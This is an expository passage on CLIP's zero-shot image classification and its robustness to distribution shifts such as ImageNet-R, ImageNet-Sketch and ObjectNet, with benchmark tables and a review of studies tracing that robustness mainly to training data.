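OpenAI first tried to train a network to produce the text for each image, but this was hard to scale up. Many different sentences could accompany a photograph of a teapot, and choosing the right one from a list is easier than writing it. The contrastive method, which trains the network to make this choice, was 4 to 10 times as efficient at reaching a given accuracy on ImageNet in small and medium-sized experiments. Vision transformers then cut the computation to a third of what ResNets needed. The best model trained for two weeks on 256 GPUs.

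### Turning class names into a classifier

After training, CLIP can sort pictures into classes it has no labelled examples of. To tell dogs from cats, a user gives the text encoder the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and keeps the two vectors. For each new picture, CLIP computes the image vector and picks the class whose text vector is closer. With a temperature of 0.01, cosine similarities of 0.28 for dog and 0.21 for cat give scores that differ by 7, so the probability of "dog" is 99.9%.

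CLIP uses a linear classifier, like the last stage of the Fisher-vector systems, which scored an image as w·x + b. In CLIP, x is the image vector, b is zero, and the text encoder supplies the weights w, which an SVM would have to learn from labelled images. For ImageNet, CLIP computes 1,000 text vectors once and reuses them for every image.

The wording of the phrase, or prompt, affects the result. A single word can be ambiguous, as with ImageNet's two "crane" classes, one for the bird and one for the machine. Captions are also rarely a single word. Adding "a photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the vectors of 80 prompts added another 3.5.

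Users can also choose class names to suit the test. One test set of video frames has a "person" class, which ImageNet lacks, so researchers count an ImageNet network as correct if it answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP can use the word "person" itself. Switching from ImageNet's class names to the test set's own raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on the video frames and by 2.3 points on ObjectNet.

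The term "zero-shot" can mislead. It means that CLIP was not trained on the labelled examples of the dataset it is tested on, but its training data still included a great many pictures of dogs, often paired with text containing the word "dog". CLIP's developers also acknowledged that they repeatedly checked its scores on validation sets during development, so those sets had some influence on the design.

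### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

CLIP's advantage is especially clear on the two sets of renditions, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, including paintings, embroidery and toys, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white drawings.

ImageNet has few renditions, because its makers asked workers to choose photographs. Networks trained on it therefore do badly on renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 scored 92.1% on ordinary photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes but only 36.1% on the renditions.

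### Two models with the same ImageNet accuracy

CLIP's developers compared their best model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet in the usual way. Both have a top-1 accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet, so any difference on another test set is also a difference in effective robustness:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
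| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The gain on ObjectNet is about 40 points, nearly as large as the drop in accuracy that Barbu and colleagues reported two years earlier. The choice of class names explains only 2.3 points of it. The result is especially informative because ObjectNet's photographs show ordinary household objects. Drawings in CLIP's training data might explain the gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but they can't explain this one.

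The 74-point difference on ImageNet-A is the least informative because the dataset's pictures were selected using a ResNet-50, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design.

OpenAI claimed that CLIP closes the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. The gap is the difference between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on seven natural shifts (the five in the table and two collections of video frames). A 75% reduction would shrink a gap of 40 points to 10. This figure is the largest reduction for any CLIP model, not the average. The table alone would suggest an even larger reduction, but ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have only 200 classes to choose from, which makes them easier in that respect and explains why CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. For a fair comparison, OpenAI calculated ImageNet accuracy on the same classes as each shifted set.

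All the CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than standard networks, including the five with ResNet image encoders, so the gain does not require the vision transformer used by the CLIP model in the table. Kaiyang Zhou and colleagues later published scores for the smallest of the five, whose encoder is a slightly modified ResNet-50. With a simple prompt, it scored 58.2% on ImageNet, 18 points below the ResNet-101 in the table, but it reached 56.0% on ImageNet-R and 33.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with the ResNet-101's 37.7% and 25.2%. A convolutional network trained the way CLIP was can therefore have most of CLIP's robustness to renditions.

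CLIP still differs from the ResNet-101 in the number and variety of its training images, its use of text and its loss function. Fang, Wortsman and colleagues tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP* and traced the robustness mainly to the training images.

### Adapting CLIP to ImageNet

An accuracy of 76.2% was well below the best ImageNet scores of the time. The obvious way to raise it is to train CLIP on ImageNet's labels. CLIP's developers first did this in the mildest form. They left the image encoder unchanged and fitted a new linear classifier to its features, using ImageNet's training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years. On the other test sets, accuracy changed as follows:

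| Test set | Change in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +5.8 |
| YouTube-BB (video frames) | +0.6 |
| ImageNet-Vid (video frames) | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |

Average accuracy on the seven sets fell by about one point, so relative robustness was slightly negative. Effective robustness fell much further, to about the level of the best earlier ImageNet models.

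The only clear gain was on ImageNetV2, whose creators had followed ImageNet's procedure. The new classifier therefore seems to have learned patterns that hold for photographs collected and sorted in that way. OpenAI compared this to a student who passes an exam by studying only past papers. CLIP's developers were more cautious in their full account of the experiment, saying they could not confidently explain why such a large improvement failed to carry over to other datasets.

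With 16 labelled images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse on the shifted sets. With more images, its ImageNet accuracy rose and the advantage in effective robustness faded, though a little remained even with the full training set.

Fine-tuning, which continues training on all of the encoder's weights, does more damage. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues measured this in 2021 and proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT. They take the weights of the original model, θ₀, and of the fine-tuned model, θ₁, and average them:

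θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, a weight that was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 afterwards becomes 0.25. The result is a single network that takes no longer to run than the original. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense, but here both models share a starting point and remain close together. The group's results for the same version of CLIP, with the five shifted sets from the comparison with ResNet-101, were:

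| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| New linear classifier only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by almost five points. Averaging raised it to 3.5 points above zero-shot CLIP's, and also slightly improved on the fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy. Of the four models, the averaged one is the best choice for accuracy on both kinds of image. However, it does not restore all of CLIP's robustness. Its accuracy is 9.9 points lower on the shifted sets than on ImageNet, compared with a drop of 3.2 points for zero-shot CLIP.

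### Scores since CLIP

Google's ALIGN followed CLIP within weeks. It used 1.8 billion image–text pairs with very little filtering and scored 76.4% on ImageNet, almost the same as CLIP. Later in 2021 Google's BASIC raised the score to 85.7% with a larger model, larger batches and 6.6 billion training examples. Several later models changed the training method as well as the scale.

One of these is SigLIP 2, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, trained on a Google collection of 10 billion images with text in 109 languages. It replaces CLIP's choice among N texts with a separate yes-or-no decision for every entry in the table of similarities:

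L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ln σ(zᵢⱼ × (t × uᵢ·vⱼ + b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), zᵢⱼ is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatched one, and the model learns t and b. SigLIP 2 is also trained to write captions and predict the features of hidden patches. With an image encoder of the same class as CLIP's (about 300 million parameters) and the same number of patches, it scored 82.5% on ImageNet and 83.0% on ObjectNet, compared with 75.5% and 69.9% for CLIP, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

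Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Perception Encoder with CLIP's contrastive loss, first on 5.4 billion image–text pairs and then on 22 million videos with computer-generated captions. The table gives zero-shot scores for the largest version of each model, mostly from their comparison. CoCa and LiT-22B are Google models from 2022 and 2023.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
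|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 88.9% | 60.2% |
| BASIC | 85.7% | 80.6% | 82.3% | 85.6% | 95.7% | 76.1% |
| CoCa | 86.3% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 77.6% |
| LiT-22B | 85.9% | 80.9% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 96.0% | – |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 76.5% |

Scores on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 have hardly moved since BASIC, while those on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A have risen by about six and seven points. Bolya and colleagues suspect that Google's older models, which used an internal labelled collection, were tuned for ImageNet. Among the models compared in *TIPSv2* (2026), Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 still rank first and second on ImageNet. The paper's own model scores 80.7%. It learned from only 116 million images and was designed mainly to match text to individual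 parts of a picture.

Bolya and colleagues also tested how much the training method matters when the data stay the same. They started from the standard CLIP method with 2.3 billion pairs and made eight changes, one after another, without increasing the total amount of computation:

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
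| Standard CLIP | 78.9% | 71.9% | 73.7% | 68.3% | 91.1% | 67.8% |
| With all eight changes | 81.3% | 75.3% | 80.9% | 82.8% | 93.8% | 71.2% |

A final stage of training on images 336 pixels wide instead of 224 added 5.7 points on ImageNet-A but only 0.5 on ImageNet. Heavier cropping, changes in brightness and saturation, and mirroring added 2.4 points on ObjectNet and 0.1 on ImageNet. The training photographs were the same, although the improved method went through them twice as many times. Better training can therefore add robustness to natural shifts, though the earlier results with AugMix and DeepAugment on ImageNetV2 might suggest otherwise. But the standard method already scored 73.7% on ObjectNet with the same pairs, about twice the score of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so the eight changes account for the smaller part of the improvement over ResNet-50.

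Perception Encoder's higher score on ObjectNet than on ImageNet does not show that unusual poses and rooms have stopped causing difficulty, because the model chooses among only 113 classes on ObjectNet and 1,000 on ImageNet. Bolya and colleagues point out that the 113-class version, which nearly everyone reports, also favours models that do well on ImageNet's classes. A zero-shot model does not need this restriction, since it can take all 313 of ObjectNet's class names as prompts. On the full set, Perception Encoder's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 79.0% and SigLIP 2's from 88.0% to 78.1%. InternVL-C, an image–text model whose image encoder has nearly three times as many parameters as Perception Encoder's, fell from 80.6% to 67.2%. Some of the decline is inevitable with more classes to confuse, but the extra 200 classes also widened Perception Encoder's lead over InternVL-C from 7.6 points to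 11.8.

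## Experiments on the cause of CLIP's robustness

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five differences from earlier networks that might explain CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution (the kinds of images in it), language in training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. The paper concluded that the distribution accounts for almost all of the robustness. Others have since examined whether captions, losses or architecture matter more than this study found, and one group has questioned whether the robustness only reflects how researchers measure it.

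The group ran no new experiment on dataset size, relying instead on the earlier finding by Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues that networks trained on less data stay on the usual line. By that reasoning, 400 million images like ImageNet's would make a network more accurate but not more robust. This is a long extrapolation, since Taori's subsets were all smaller than ImageNet.

### ImageNet-Captions

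A fair test of language needs images with both class labels and their original text. ImageNet's standard release has no text, but an earlier release of the full collection listed the web addresses of its 14 million images, many of them on Flickr. Fang and colleagues used the Flickr addresses to retrieve the titles, descriptions and tags the photographers had written. After removing duplicates, offensive text and images outside the competition's training set, they had 463,622 images with text, which they called ImageNet-Captions. The titles include "A Phone Call at Night" for a photograph of a payphone and "Reflected Duck" for one of a drake. For 94% of the images, the text includes the class name.

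They then trained the same ResNet-50 image encoder in two ways. One version learned from the captions with CLIP's contrastive loss, and the other learned from the class labels with the ordinary softmax loss. On the full set, the captions gave an ImageNet accuracy of 31.5% and the labels gave 48.7%. A fair comparison of robustness needs models of similar accuracy, and the label-trained networks that used only 30% or 40% of the images come close:

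| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

If captions or the contrastive loss added robustness, accuracy in the middle row should be above the rough midpoint of the other two rows. It is about two points above that midpoint on ObjectNet, but about one point below it on each of the other three sets. Even if the ObjectNet gain is real, it is much smaller than the 40 points by which OpenAI's CLIP beat a ResNet-101 on that dataset.

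Half a million captions may be too few to learn much about language. To test this, the researchers trained a new image encoder on ImageNet-Captions while keeping fixed the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million texts. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, but accuracy on the shifted test sets rose only as much as the usual linear trend predicts. Replacing every caption with "A photo of a" and the class name raised ImageNet accuracy to 50.5%, again without adding robustness. The other words in the captions had apparently made ImageNet's classes harder to learn.

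All these models are much less accurate than CLIP, so the conclusion depends on the lines continuing in the same direction at higher accuracy. Language may help only when the images are more varied than ImageNet's.

### YFCC-15M with almost no language

YFCC-15M contains 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP-style models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line, so Fang and colleagues removed as much of the language as they could to test whether the robustness would disappear.

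They started with a vision transformer trained with SimCLR on the images alone. To get class labels, they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet's classes. If a caption contained exactly one, they used that class as the label; otherwise they discarded the image. This left 1.7 million images, or 11% of the set, spread unevenly over 953 classes. One class had 280,351 images and another had only one. The other 47 classes, including "sea lion", had none. To compensate, they sampled equally from each class, and they trained for a single pass.

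| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average of shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels from captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models keep about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. The second model still depends on text for its labels, but it finds them with a plain word search instead of language learning and has no text encoder. Most of its accuracy came from the image-only pretraining. In trials without that step, training on the labelled images gave at most 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet.

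Fang and colleagues therefore argue that CLIP's robustness comes from training on varied web images, and that language helps indirectly by letting researchers use these images without first sorting them into classes.

### Prompts and the contrastive loss

The group tested more than a hundred prompt variations on a trained CLIP model. They used between 1 and 80 phrases per class, changed the class names and their synonyms, and surrounded the names with random words. The prompt often had a large effect on accuracy. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only because they made the model less accurate. The group got the same change by mixing random guesses into the model's predictions.

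The ImageNet-Captions experiment had already tested the contrastive loss together with captions. To test the loss alone, Fang and colleagues examined several networks pretrained by contrastive methods on ImageNet's images without text, including a later version of SimCLR. These networks had little or no effective robustness. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image and use no contrastive loss, did somewhat better but were still much less robust than CLIP. The group could not explain this gain, but it suggests that the training objective can matter a little.

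Testing the factors one by one could miss some that produce robustness only in combination, such as captions and varied images. The YFCC experiment makes this less likely, because removing nearly all of the language while keeping the varied images reduced robustness only slightly.

### Web images without text

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, using 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's data. They trained some models on the image–text pairs and others on the images alone. The image-only models used DINOv2's method, which trains a network to produce similar features for differently altered views of the same image.

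With a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, the best image-only model reached 86.5% accuracy, and a previously released MetaCLIP model reached 86.4%. The image-only model was much larger but had seen fewer examples (8 billion, compared with 12.8 billion). The same kind of model trained on ImageNet's images was less accurate and did not improve with size. The image-only result therefore depended on the web images as well as the training method. These scores are for ordinary photographs, though, so they do not measure robustness.

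The model in *DINOv3* also learned without text and was tested on shifted images. A linear classifier on its features beat DINOv2 by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. It roughly matched the best text-trained models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A it beat SigLIP 2 and came close to Perception Encoder. A model can therefore do very well on shifted images without learning from text, at least once it has ImageNet's labels for the final classifier. The comparison doesn't rule out a contribution from text in the other models, because they also differ in their images, size and training method. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that text also has a practical advantage, since an image-only model cannot classify from class names until someone connects it to language.

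### Captions that describe the object

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that language and the contrastive loss do add robustness when the captions are detailed enough. Suppose that most photographs of cows show them on grass. Grass looks much the same in each photograph, while cows vary in colour, shape and pose, so grass may be the easier clue for a network trained on labels. Contrastive training also requires the network to distinguish one cow picture from another, and a caption such as "brown cow lying down" helps it learn what cows look like.

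In their simplified mathematical version, each image has two numbers. The object number z₁ varies around the correct label, +1 or −1, with variance σ². The background number z₂ stays close to +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in a share p of the training images, but has no connection with it at test time. If the captions describe everything, contrastive training produces a classifier that takes the sign of

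score = (1 + σ²) × z₁ + (2p − 1) × z₂

With σ² = 1 and p close to 1, the weights on z₁ and z₂ are 2 and about 1. A typical cow on sand has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so its score is about 1 and the classifier is right. If the captions give only the class, the weight on z₁ drops to 1, the score falls to about 0, and the classifier does no better than chance. Under the model's assumptions, an earlier theorem by Sagawa and colleagues shows that training on labels gives at most two-thirds accuracy at test time. Xue and colleagues proved that contrastive training with full captions gives at least 81%, while no classifier could exceed 85%.

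The experiments on real photographs are less convincing. In most of them, the group trained only a small three-layer network on top of encoders already trained on other data. For a given accuracy on unshifted images, contrastive training gave higher accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, and replacing the captions with class labels reduced this advantage. But the contrastive models were less accurate on unshifted images, so both kinds of model scored about the same on shifted ones.

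These results may be compatible with those from ImageNet-Captions. Flickr users seldom describe how an object looks, and the theory predicts little benefit from captions without such descriptions. Training on careful descriptions might give different results. But CLIP learned from ordinary web text, so the Flickr captions probably provide better evidence of where its robustness came from.

### Labels and captions on the same web images

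Training on captions instead of labels can affect robustness even when the images stay the same. *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared CLIP-style models with ordinary classifiers whose labels came from searching the captions. The classifiers were sometimes more robust when trained on LAION or Conceptual Captions, another collection of web images, but always less robust when trained on YFCC. For example, with 2.2 million YFCC images, the CLIP-style model scored 16.7% on ImageNet and 10.8% on the shifted sets, while the classifier scored 15.1% and 8.4%.

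The words used in the search also mattered. With the default names of ImageNet's classes and about the same number of images, the classifier scored only 12.4% and 6.5%, so part of the difference between labels and captions may come from how well the search works. Unlike the classifier that almost matched CLIP on YFCC-15M, these classifiers had no image-only pretraining. The results show that the method has some effect, but they do not support a general benefit from language, because the better method differs between datasets.

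In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) later built a training collection for 100 ImageNet classes, combining hand-labelled photographs with images from LAION and YFCC labelled from their captions. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary labels on 2.4 million of these images was about as accurate on both ordinary and shifted images as the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The comparison favours the network trained on labels, because CLIP was not trained specifically for these classes. Even so, it shows that a network can reach this accuracy without caption supervision, a contrastive loss or hundreds of millions of images.

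The paper also gives scores for a ResNet-50 trained on the standard ImageNet set:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Ordinary accuracy, 100 classes | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| The mixed collection, 2.4 million images | 92.7% | 70.2% |

The networks in both rows have the same architecture and loss, but the second scores 20 points higher on the shifted sets despite being slightly worse on ordinary photographs. This fits the view that the training images matter most for robustness.

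### Architecture

The same experiments suggest that architecture has some influence. Feuer and colleagues compared two published models trained only on ImageNet, VGG-16 from 2014 and VOLO, a much newer design based on attention. VGG-16 scored 71.6% on ImageNet and averaged 26.6% on four shifted sets, while VOLO scored 85.7% and averaged 59.4%.

Any model with higher accuracy would be expected to show some of that gain, and average shifted accuracy does not separate this effect from added robustness. The largest improvement, 51 points, was on ImageNet-A, where scores climb steeply once a network passes ResNet-50's accuracy. The gains of about 30 points on sketches and renditions are harder to explain by higher accuracy alone, but published models also differ in how they were trained. When the group trained its own networks on the same images, a small vision transformer scored 46.4% on the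 shifted sets, compared with 65.5% for a ResNet-50. Newer architectures are therefore not always more robust, particularly when data are limited.

*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader claim for architecture. The researchers examined the weights of 116 models for images, text, proteins and other data. Each layer's weights form a matrix that stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and the amounts of stretching make up its spectrum. A single statistic of the spectrum, applied to all the models, predicted robustness poorly, with a correlation of about 0.25. When the researchers chose a separate statistic for each of 15 combinations of architecture and training method, the average correlation rose to 0.82. Choosing one for each architecture gave 0.75, and choosing one for each training method gave 0.48.

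Bae and colleagues conclude that architecture and training method together shape the spectrum, which governs robustness. Their evidence is mostly correlational, and some groups of models are very small. Among the six CLIP-style vision transformers, the number of parameters predicted robustness at least as well as the chosen statistic. In the two cases where they altered a model's weights and measured its features, robustness improved even though the features moved in the direction that should have reduced it. The study may help people choose among similar models, but it does not hold the training images fixed, so it cannot show how much of CLIP's robustness is due to architecture.

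### Six sources of web images

If the training images are the main cause of CLIP's robustness, the choice of web images matters. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 image encoders on six collections of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and RedCaps, which is drawn from 350 hand-picked Reddit communities.

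No data source produced the most robust models on every test. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, models trained on all six sources fell on practically the same line. Wikipedia, though carefully curated, was not generally better than sources with little filtering.

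The group trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. Their robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from YFCC alone and models trained on 15 million from LAION alone. Training on all 30 million pairs gave the same robustness as the smaller mixture. As the group changed the proportions, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained models had much the same effect as mixing their data.

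A simple linear model explains why this might happen. Suppose a classifier separates two classes along a direction θ, which it learns from the training data. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the best directions for the standard and shifted tests, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how cleanly the classes separate in each. Nguyen and colleagues showed that, with enough data and dimensions,

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ s × Φ⁻¹(acc₁), where s = [cos(θ₂, θ) × ρ₂] / [cos(θ₁, θ) × ρ₁]

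The slope s depends on the source of the training images. The number of images and the training method affect only how far along the line a model lies.

For example, suppose ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal. Source A's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the best direction for photographs and 0.6 with the best direction for sketches, so its slope is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. Source B's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with both, so its slope is 1. If the two sources have equally strong signals, a classifier trained on an equal mixture of them learns the average of their directions. Its slope is (0.6 + 0.8)/(0.9 + 0.8), or 0.82, so adding A's images to B's makes the classifier less robust to sketches.

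The linear model also suggests that filtering with a robust model produces more robust training data, because it moves the data's direction towards that of the filtering model. LAION's makers had filtered its pairs with one of OpenAI's CLIP models. This filtering may therefore explain some of LAION's robustness, though the group did not test this directly.

These experiments rule out more web data as a sufficient explanation, at least at this scale. They also cast doubt on the word "diverse", which Fang and colleagues use for the training distributions that produce robustness. A mixture of YFCC and LAION should be at least as diverse as either alone, yet it is less robust than the better of the two. Robustness seems to depend more on how closely the training images resemble those in a particular test.

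### ImageNet or web images as the baseline

That resemblance also complicates the measurement of effective robustness, which takes ImageNet accuracy as its baseline. For a model trained on YFCC, ImageNet's validation set is already a mild shift. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when YFCC supplies the baseline instead.

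They made a YFCC test set by searching captions for ImageNet's class names and holding out a balanced sample of the images. They then compared the same models and ImageNetV2 scores using two different baselines. Among models with the same ImageNet accuracy, those trained on YFCC generally did better on ImageNetV2. When models were matched on YFCC accuracy instead, those trained on ImageNet mostly did better and so looked more robust.

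For example, suppose an ImageNet model scores 60% on ImageNet and 50% on the YFCC test, a YFCC model scores 50% on ImageNet and 60% on the YFCC test, and both score 45% on a shifted set. Suppose also that ImageNet models with 60% on ImageNet typically score 45% on the shifted set, and those with 50% typically score 35%. The YFCC model then appears to have 10 points of effective robustness, because it scores 45% where the ImageNet trend predicts 35%. If YFCC models follow the same pattern on their own test, the ImageNet model appears to have the same 10 points when the YFCC test is the baseline. Each model looks robust when the baseline is the other model's test, because its lower score there leads to a lower prediction for the shifted set.

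Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both tests together. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the web test, the prediction is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

and effective robustness is the actual shifted accuracy minus β(x, y). Here expit reverses the logit and turns the result back into an accuracy. Instead of a line, the formula describes a plane, whose weights w₁, w₂ and b come from a regression over many models. With w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.4, both models in the example have a predicted accuracy of about 45%, and neither has any effective robustness.

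To fit the plane, the group used models trained on ImageNet, on a web collection, and on mixtures of the two. It did this once for YFCC and once for LAION, with more than 100 models each time. The table gives average effective robustness in points over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet:

| Models | ImageNet as baseline | Both tests as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, in the YFCC comparison | −1.57 | 0.07 |
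| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, in the LAION comparison | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The ImageNet models have negative scores in the first column because the group fitted its line through all the models, not just those trained on ImageNet. The difference between the two types of model is therefore larger than the web models' scores alone, at about 4 points for YFCC and 11 for LAION. With both baselines, it falls to 0.7 points for YFCC and almost nothing for LAION.

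Adding the second baseline also makes the predictions much more accurate. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R scores, and the two accuracies together explained 98%. For ImageNet-Sketch, the figure rose from 28% to 94%. The same correction removed most of the apparent advantage of ImageNet networks over CIFAR-10 networks on new versions of CIFAR-10.

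Some models outside the regression kept part of their advantage. For CLIP models that others trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, but 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Models that combined CLIP with SimCLR on YFCC kept 3.2 of their 10.6 points. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the SimCLR result, because SimCLR's altered images may change the training distribution. They cannot apply the method directly to OpenAI's CLIP because its training data are private.

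The objection hardly affects Fang and colleagues' central comparisons. The two ImageNet-Captions models learned from the same images, as did the two YFCC models, so a change of baseline should not favour one over the other. Their finding that captions and the contrastive loss add little robustness therefore still holds. Both papers also conclude that the choice of training images explains most of the difference in robustness between CLIP-style models and ImageNet networks.

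Researchers disagree about what the difference means. If training on web images helped a model handle unfamiliar images in general, the model should still have an advantage after correcting for both baselines. On average it has almost none, which suggests that web-trained models do well on a different range of images rather than handling distribution shifts better.

Even with a score of zero, LAION models recognise more sketches than ImageNet models of the same ImageNet accuracy, so they are still the better choice for classifying sketches. If the LAION test set contains drawings, as web collections often do, a model that has learned from drawings will score higher on it. The second baseline then predicts a higher score on sketches, and subtracting that prediction removes the benefit that the web images provided.

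The correction also assumes that ImageNet and the web test resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted sets. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption becomes uncertain for models trained on very large collections. Sets like ImageNet-Sketch may no longer be out-of-distribution for such models.

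## Whether web-trained models generalise or have seen similar images

A model trained on web images might recognise a sketch of a whippet for either of two reasons. It may have learned features from varied images that hold across styles, including styles absent from its training set. Or the training set may have contained many dog sketches, perhaps even the test sketch itself. Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness mainly to its training images, which fits either explanation. To distinguish between them, researchers have retrained models without images similar to the test images, and have tested models on distortions that are rare on the web.

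### LAION-400M

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most attempts to reproduce CLIP use the LAION collections because CLIP's training data are private. *LAION-400M* (2021) presents the first of these collections as a community effort to give the public a dataset large enough to train such models from scratch. According to TensorFlow, its image-text pairs come from random web pages collected between 2014 and 2021 by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. LAION's makers used CLIP to filter out pairs whose image and text had a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose after people had judged how well images and texts matched. In *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, Schuhmann (2021) warned users that nobody had curated the collection beyond such filtering.

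LAION-400M is a good but inexact substitute for the data OpenAI used to train CLIP. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scores 62.9% on ImageNet and 43.9% on ObjectNet, while OpenAI's model, which uses the same small vision transformer, scores 63.4% and 44.1%. The LAION-trained model scores seven points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and ten points lower on ImageNet-A.

### Removing the closest images

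Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began by looking for copies of test images in the training data. They measured the similarity of two pictures as the cosine between their vectors in a CLIP model, which reflects both content and style. Near duplicates are pairs that differ only by something like a slight crop or shift:

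| Test set | Images | With a near duplicate in ImageNet | With a near duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

About 3.1% of the sketches have a near duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet's validation images, the figures are 0.14% in LAION and 2.7% in ImageNet's training set. Duplicates alone cannot explain CLIP's lead on sketches, because they would have raised its accuracy by only 3.1 points even if CLIP got every duplicated sketch right and would otherwise have got them all wrong.

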